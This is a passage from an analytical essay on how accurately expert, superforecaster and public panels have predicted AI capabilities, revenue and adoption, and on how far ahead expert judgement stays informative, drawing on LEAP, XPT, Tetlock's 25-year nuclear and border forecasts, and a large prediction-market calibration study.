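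People's written reasons help to separate their expectations about the mathematics from their expectations about the Clay institute's rules. LEAP's report on the second survey notes that many people with low forecasts cited the two-year rule, so they may not have thought a proof was far off. Others wrote that AI lacked the creativity for such problems or would need an entirely new design. The outcome counts against their view, whatever the Clay institute does.

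Mayland's forecast for 2030 depended most on how seriously he took a claim by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Many panellists with high forecasts cited this claim, while those with low forecasts mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. One quoted the Clay institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. OpenAI reached a solution first, about 20 months after Hassabis's statement, which was close to the 18 months he had suggested.

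### Time horizons, revenue and use at work

METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can handle by how long human experts need to do them. Its 80% time horizon is the task length at which an AI succeeds 80% of the time. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

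The year's best result can only rise from there, so the medians will probably turn out too low. Panellists also forecast when the horizon would reach eight hours. Experts said 2030, superforecasters 2028 and the public 2037. Going from 3.1 hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings, so even if the horizon doubled only once a year, it would pass eight hours in autumn 2027.

Todd, who joined LEAP in August 2025, scored his own forecasts alongside other people's. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given, and for the other two it came much sooner than he expected. His forecast of six hours for METR's 80% horizon still seemed on track in October. His results are useful because he published his mistakes, but he chose which forecasts to discuss, and some of the deadlines had not arrived.

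Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue (current revenue projected over a full year) of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July. *AI 2027*, a scenario describing extremely rapid progress, projected that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Overall, however, events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

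Company leaders did better than Todd had expected. He concludes that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. "Slightly" is generous, since 18 months is three times as long as six. Leaders may be better informed because they know about unreleased models, but they also benefit when investors expect rapid progress. We can't tell how much either factor matters from a record of only 18 months, all of them a time of fast progress.

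#### The wrong starting point

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated people's use of AI at work. Most expected a share of 4% by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But the panellists had started from FRI's outdated figure of 2%, not the revised 4.1%. If the figures are comparable, they overestimated how fast AI use would grow, because they expected the share to double and it rose by 39%, from 4.1% to 5.7%.

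An outdated figure also affected the revenue forecasts in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, a review of 421 people's predictions. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, but the companies reached $30.4 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, but OpenAI and Anthropic alone were already earning $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Applying the forecasters' expected growth rate to $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion, so the outdated figure explains less than half of the error.

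### Forecasts that were too high

The same 421 people's median forecasts of AI test scores were mostly close to the actual results, though such a group might be expected to overestimate AI. The AI Digest, which ran the survey, had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
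|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were too low for Cybench and OSWorld, and too high for SWE-bench Verified and public concern. Forecasters who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected it later.

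Another group's forecasts for FrontierMath were much too high. Fifteen forecasters who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median of 65.7%, and even the bottom of their middle range was 52%. In August 2025, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of LEAP's panel expected. Three groups made very different forecasts for the same test within about a year, and LEAP's panel of prominent experts gave the lowest. The AI Digest's survey told respondents that OpenAI's o3 had scored 24%, while LEAP told its panel that the best score was 19%, but this five-point gap can't explain most of the difference in the forecasts.

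Predictions about jobs have done worse than predictions about test scores. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would replace radiologists within five years. A decade later, hospitals can choose from about a hundred approved AI systems for reading scans, and forecasters expect the number of radiologists to grow. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes Hinton as saying that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who only read scans and never talked to anyone. Townhall, a conservative site, uses the mistake to argue against regulating AI, but one forecast is weak evidence for that.

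Forecasters in surveys have mostly underestimated what AI can do, but they have been roughly right about its effects on the economy so far. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right, while those who predicted that it would transform the world have yet to see much growth or job loss. This is a fair criticism of the boldest predictions from the industry, but Todd reports that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there have been none.

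### Why forecasts of AI's abilities were too low

#### Base rates

Many of LEAP's more cautious panellists pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one Millennium Prize Problem in 25 years. At that rate, the chance of another solution is 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The experts' median forecasts were 10%, 20% and 60%. These forecasts are consistent with experts relying on the past rate and adding something for AI only in the long run, though the close match for the two nearer dates may be a coincidence.

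Even that base rate may have been too high. Mayland noted that the problems had been open for about 100 years on average, counting the years both before and after the prize was set up. One solution among seven problems over that time implies about a 4% chance that at least one of the remaining six would be solved by 2030. Both rates are based on people working without today's AI, so they became poor guides once AI began doing mathematics too.

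Base rates were still useful for some questions. On the XPT's 38 questions, predicting no change was at least as accurate as the typical forecaster, and people would have forecast carbon capture better if they had relied more on the past. It is hard to tell in advance when the past has stopped being a good guide.

#### Straight lines

Todd blames some of his errors on assuming that every percentage point is equally hard to gain. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who sees a rise from 2% to 4% and expects two more points next year will forecast too low a score. The doubling can't continue near 100%, where only the hardest problems are left.

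But extending the trend in FrontierMath scores in a straight line would have been more accurate than the forecasts of LEAP's experts. The best score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 19% in April 2025, the figure FRI gave panellists. At that rate, it would reach 75% sometime in 2026. The experts must have expected progress to slow sharply, perhaps because the first jump came from a new type of model and they doubted there would be another. Two data points are also weak evidence of a trend, particularly as OpenAI had already reported 24% for o3.

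When forecasters extend a past trend, their choice of starting date matters more than the shape of the line they fit. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of AI capability. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by 6 points a year. A forecaster relying on the slower trend would have expected less than half the improvement that followed. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two.

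Forecasters could also have looked for signs that the next gains were within reach. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that when the best score in a single run was 29%, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. A model that occasionally solves a problem may only need to become more reliable to score higher.

#### Questions chosen because the answer was in doubt

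Organisers pick tests that current AI mostly fails, because forecasts about tests that models have already mastered aren't very informative. Leaving out easy questions makes forecasters look less accurate, as it did with Tetlock's early questions. This alone shouldn't make their forecasts too low, because uncertain questions can turn out either way and respondents know that the tests are new.

When writers choose which forecasts to discuss after seeing some results, their choice is more likely to make forecasts look too low than too high. A forecast that AI will score 75% in 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but nobody can show that it was too high until the end of 2030. The same bias can arise within a single year. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions as of 13 August. One prediction was that AI would not play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old that year. It had already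 failed, because a model finished one of the games in June after about 50 hours of play. A prediction that AI would do something in 2026 could not fail until 31 December.

This affects every comparison of LEAP's 2030 and 2040 forecasts with results from 2026. The forecasts for FrontierMath and the Millennium Prize Problems were too cautious, but nobody can know yet whether other forecasts for the same years were too high. The scores for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and they show that the AI Digest's respondents guessed too high on some questions and too low on others.

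#### One surprise counted many times

Epoch AI found that results on FrontierMath and OSWorld were quite strongly correlated with results on the three tests of programming and machine-learning skill, probably because a better model is better at most things. If AI in general improves faster than people expected, their forecasts will be too low on all five tests, and it would be a mistake to count this as five separate failures of judgement.

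In the XPT, experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters did. If the outcomes were unrelated, multiplying these ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' forecasts. If all four resulted from one surprise, the odds are closer to 3 to 1, which is far too weak to conclude that experts generally forecast AI better.

People who are uncertain about the overall pace of progress should give wide ranges on every question that depends on it, so correlation between the questions doesn't excuse the forecasts. The underestimates in 2021, 2022 and 2025 are also harder to attribute to a single surprise. The results are good evidence that many forecasters were slow to recognise how fast AI's measurable abilities were improving. They don't show that the same people's forecasts will be too low next year, particularly as Todd reports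 that his improved after he corrected his mistakes.

### What a fair test of bias needs

A fair test would take a complete list of questions, fixed before anyone knows the answers, and score each one at its deadline. FRI already has such a list for LEAP. Whoever runs the test would also have to decide in advance how to handle revised data and corrected benchmarks, because forecasts of AI use at work and of FrontierMath scores look quite different depending on the version used.

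Even a good forecaster's median is too low half the time, so a median that was too low is not enough to show bias. LEAP's quantiles allow a better check. Suppose 20 out of 40 outcomes fall above the 75% quantiles, when calibrated forecasters would expect ten. If the questions are unrelated, the count typically varies by 2.7 by chance, so an excess of ten would be very strong evidence of bias. If the correlation between any two results is 0.5, the count typically varies by about 12, and the same excess would be unremarkable.

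More questions about this year's models therefore won't help much. FRI would need results from several years, ideally including one in which progress was slower than people expected. It should report test scores, adoption and economic effects separately. It could also score simple forecasting rules on the same questions, as it did for the XPT, to see whether forecasters did worse than a trend line or the trend had changed.

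After 2027, FRI can settle LEAP's question about self-driving vehicles, which will be a useful test of adoption. The median expert expected them to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips that year. Mayland expected 2.2% because he thought regulation and manufacturing would hold the companies back even if the technology worked. His forecast is roughly what doubling the 2024 share every year would give. An XPT question about whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists can be settled in 2030. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that he would, and experts gave 9%.

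## How far ahead expert judgement remains informative

By the end of 2030, FRI will know how accurate LEAP's experts were over about five years. Governments also want to know about 2050 and 2100, but accurate five-year forecasts are a reason to trust the experts about those dates only if accuracy falls slowly as the forecast period gets longer.

Tetlock's research on shorter periods has produced mixed results. In *Expert Political Judgment*, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead, though Tetlock and colleagues note that the rate of decline varied with the region, the period and the kind of event. In the ACE tournament, superforecasters could see about eight months further ahead than ordinary forecasters, but that doesn't show whether skill helps over decades.

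Old predictions are little help in working out how far ahead expert judgement remains informative. *How feasible is long range forecasting* describes Open Philanthropy's attempt to learn from past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to judge, and few forecasters had stated their confidence in numbers. Open Philanthropy points out that even precise forecasts can become impossible to check, for instance if an agency stops collecting reliable data on the subject before the forecast date.

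### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock asked some long-range questions in 1988 and 1997 as a sideline to his main study. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. He and his colleagues chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance. An informed person in 1997 might have guessed which countries would build nuclear weapons by 2022, but could not have named the American president that year.

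Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They gave the probability that each country on a list would test a nuclear weapon and declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also forecast border changes and secessions. Tetlock and colleagues counted people as experts on a topic if it was a large part of their professional work. This gave 15 nuclear experts across the two years and nine border experts. The others were highly educated generalists. Everyone spent about a minute on each country.

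India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea tested one in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists and India was on one, so five of the 42 questions about the next 25 years resolved Yes. Nine of the 40 border questions also resolved Yes, including those on Sudan, Russia and Ukraine, and Serbia and Kosovo. The Brier scores below cover all three horizons.

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
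|---|---|---|
| Experts' Brier score | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Non-experts' Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Score for giving every event the overall frequency | about 0.077 | 0.128 |
| Experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 23% | 24% |
| Non-experts' forecasts above 50% that proved wrong | 45% | 27% |

The nuclear experts clearly beat the non-experts, mainly because they were better at telling which countries were likely to acquire nuclear weapons. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. On borders, the experts did not clearly beat the non-experts, and the small difference in the table could easily be due to chance.

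Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear experts could draw on firmer science. Engineers know what it takes to build a bomb, while political scientists have no comparable account of what causes borders to change. This is plausible, but with only two topics to compare, many other differences between the topics could explain the result.

#### Did accuracy fall?

The nuclear experts' average Brier score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25 years, partly because a larger share of the questions resolved Yes at 25 years. Only one of the 42 five-year questions resolved Yes, so someone who gave every country a 2.4% chance would have scored 0.023, almost as good as the experts. At 25 years, 12% resolved Yes, and someone who gave every country that chance would have scored 0.105, about twice the experts' error. The experts' knowledge therefore helped more at 25 years than at five,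 even though their scores were worse.

Forecasts about borders 25 years ahead scored about 0.15, compared with 0.17 for using the overall frequency as the forecast. These comparisons put the forecasters at a disadvantage, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known how often such events would happen over the next 25 years.

The difference between nuclear experts and non-experts has a p-value below 0.001, but this overstates the strength of the evidence because the test treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and horizon as separate cases. All the Yes answers came from three countries. Sceptics can also object that many of the questions were easy, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the experts still did better on the hard cases alone. The experts would also still have done better if Iran had built a weapon.

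Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores and extended it to 100 years. On that projection, nuclear experts would still beat someone who always says 50%, while border forecasters would lose their advantage soon after 50 years. The projection deserves little weight because the curve is based on only three horizons and eventually rises to a Brier score of 1, far worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%. That strategy is also a weak benchmark for events that rarely happen.

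### A million forecasts

In a much larger study covering shorter periods, a team led by the psychologist Michael Gilead of Tel Aviv University checked 1,014,122 forecasts from Metaculus and three prediction markets (Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold). The forecasts cover a decade and 12 subject areas, and look hours to years ahead. The preprint was called *The knowability of the future*, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in October 2026.

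Overall, events that the platforms gave a probability of p% happened about p% of the time. A forecaster can do better than this, although Tabarrok (2026) writes "Can't beat that" in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*. Someone who gives every event the overall frequency is also perfectly calibrated, but can't tell which events will happen.

The Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. They became more accurate after that mostly because of better discrimination, meaning that people got better at telling which events would happen. An early forecast of 30% can therefore be a reliable probability even though the outcome is still uncertain.

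A quarter of a contract's life may be very short, though. The first quarter of a 40-day contract ends 30 days before the deadline. Good calibration at that point is no evidence about forecasts for 2050, and ten years of data can't include any resolved 25-year forecasts.

#### Errors by subject

The platforms gave probabilities that were too high for military conflict, international relations and technology, and too low for election-related events. Gilead told the Israeli newspaper Globes that when markets gave security events a 75% chance, they happened about 63% of the time. People forecast war better than peace, which he attributes to wishful thinking.

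Good overall calibration can hide errors like these, because about 80% of the questions were about sport and economics. If security questions made up 3% of all those priced at 75%, a 12-point error on them would change the share of events that happened in the whole group by less than half a point. A market's record on war questions is therefore more relevant to judging the risk of war than its overall calibration.

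The result for technology is compatible with the surveys in which people underestimated AI's test scores, since the direction of error on one set of technology questions is a poor guide to the direction on another. A market might overestimate the chance that a company will release a product by Friday while a panel underestimates what AI will be able to do in five years.

Some subjects are also harder to predict at any distance. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* notes that sports leagues use salary caps and draft systems to keep teams evenly matched. In the sports study it discusses, prediction markets beat a guess of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points, while Metaculus's professional forecasters beat it by 0.13 on their questions. No living expert fully understands AI and economics. The post suggests that someone who did might find it almost entirely predictable whether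 AI will take most jobs by 2050, though the answer also depends on laws that nobody has written yet.

### Can short-run accuracy show whom to trust?

Nobody can wait until 2100 to find out whose forecasts for that year are accurate. One hope is that people who forecast accurately now will also be more accurate than others about the distant future. If their estimates of existential risk were consistently higher or lower than other people's, governments could move towards their view.

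The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result has at least three possible explanations, which have different implications.

Luck strongly affects scores over only a few dozen questions, which weakens any correlation with them. Suppose skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and concern about 2100 would then appear as 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 169 people, a correlation must be about 0.15 to be statistically significant, so FRI would miss the link about half the time. A true correlation of 0.7 would appear as 0.35, which FRI would almost certainly detect. The result is therefore better evidence against a strong link than against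 a modest one.

If everyone in a group forecasts about equally well, we can't learn much about what good forecasters believe by ranking them. Suppose skill and concern have a correlation of 0.4 among people with a wide range of ability. In a group whose skill varies half as much, the correlation would be only about 0.21. The most and least accurate groups in the XPT were just 0.18 standard deviations apart, so too little variation in skill could have hidden a link between skill and concern. This is uncertain because individuals within each group may have differed by more.

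Short-range and long-range forecasting may be unrelated skills. Someone can forecast the price of hydrogen well by sticking close to the current trend, but that habit doesn't help her decide which past events to compare with machines that are more capable than people.

FRI could split the resolved questions into two random halves and check how well people's scores on one half predict their scores on the other. If they predict them poorly, the test is too noisy to reveal much about 2100, but if they predict them well, the near-zero correlations are stronger evidence that no link exists. The questions that resolve in 2030 will also help, because they test forecasts made eight years ahead.

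#### Forecasts of nuclear war

The 1997 forecasters also estimated the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Their average answers show that a good forecasting record may not settle a long-range question, even when it distinguishes two groups.

| Period from 1997 | Nuclear proliferation experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
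| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

There was no nuclear war by 2022, so the experts have the better scores so far. But both groups gave almost the same answer for 2097, so knowing which was more accurate barely changes the estimate.

Experts and non-experts may agree about 2097 partly because the non-experts raised their probabilities too little for the longer period. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance over 25 years becomes 1 − 0.89⁴ = 37% over a century, close to the experts' 40%. The non-experts' 18% becomes 55%, well above the 42% they gave. Averaging different people's answers can cause some of this gap. But the same forecasters also tended to raise their probabilities too slowly over longer periods on proliferation and borders, and the proliferation experts came closest to the correct calculation.

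The ranking would also have reversed if a single war had broken out by 2007. The experts' average Brier score for the 10- and 25-year forecasts would then have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. Nobody can tell whether the experts were right that the risk was low or whether war was avoided by luck.

### Probabilities for events without a precedent

Some critics think people shouldn't put numbers on events such as extinction caused by AI, because there are no past cases to count. A forecast of 3% looks like a measurement, though the same person might have said 1% or 10% on another day. *The promises and pitfalls of long term forecasting* argues that long-range tournament forecasts "read more like opinion polls" than predictions. Tetlock and colleagues describe sceptics who worry that such research will falsely reassure people that the unknowable is knowable.

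A related argument is that the rarest events can matter most. Suppose that in any decade there is a 10% chance of a war that kills 1 million people, a 3% chance of one that kills 10 million and a 1% chance of one that kills 100 million. The expected deaths are 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million, so the least likely war accounts for more than two-thirds of the total. A forecaster who puts the chance of that war at 0.3% instead of 1% halves her estimate of total expected deaths, from 1.4 million to 700,000, with almost no effect on her expected Brier score. She can therefore have an excellent record and still badly misjudge most of the expected harm.

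This is a good reason to distrust a record built on ordinary questions, but a weaker reason to avoid numbers. If one forecaster means 0.3% and another means 1%, and both say "very unlikely", readers can't see the difference. Without numbers, superforecasters and experts in the XPT could have agreed that extinction from AI was unlikely and not noticed that their estimates differed eightfold.

Defenders of numerical forecasts also point out that officials' decisions imply probabilities even when the officials refuse to give a number. If a government cares only about expected cost and refuses to spend $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss, it is acting as though the chance of the loss is below 1%. But this doesn't show that an expert's estimate would be any better than the officials' own.

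In their RAND review, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts as a guide to which scenarios need a plan, which depends less on exact figures. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. But a government can't prepare equally for everything, so it still needs a rough idea of which scenarios are likelier. It can ask for probability ranges and check whether its decision changes within them.

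### One decision under two estimates

Suppose a government had considered three ways to prepare for sudden job losses, and had used two XPT forecasts as the chance of AGI by 2030. The forecasts were actually about whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1% while experts gave 9%. The costs and benefits in this example are invented.

| Option | Cost now | Loss avoided if AGI arrives | Expected net benefit at 1% | Expected net benefit at 9% |
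|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write an emergency plan | $20 million | $5 billion | $30 million | $430 million |
| Build a new benefits system | $1 billion | $20 billion | −$800 million | $800 million |
| Retrain workers in advance | $5 billion | $20 billion | −$4.8 billion | −$3.2 billion |

Under either group's estimate, the government should write the emergency plan and shouldn't pay for the retraining. Only the decision on the benefits system depends on which group it believes, because that option breaks even at a probability of 5%, which lies between the two estimates.

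The government might avoid that choice too. Sarma and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which signs would trigger a new assessment. Suppose officials spend $50 million designing the benefits system and build it only if there are clear signs that AGI is close. If AGI arrives, starting late means they avoid a loss of $10 billion instead of $20 billion, which leaves $9 billion after the $1 billion cost of building. The expected net benefit is 0.01 × $9 billion − $50 million = $40 million under the superforecasters' estimate and $760 million under the experts'. Waiting is now worthwhile under both, and under the experts' it is only $40 million worse than building at once.

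These figures assume that the signs always appear in time and are never false alarms. Even without false alarms, a 1% chance of AGI makes the delayed plan worth its cost only if the government would get enough warning in at least 56% of the cases where AGI arrives. With a 9% chance, enough warning in about 6% of those cases would do. Officials would therefore also need a forecast of how much warning they would get, which neither group gave.
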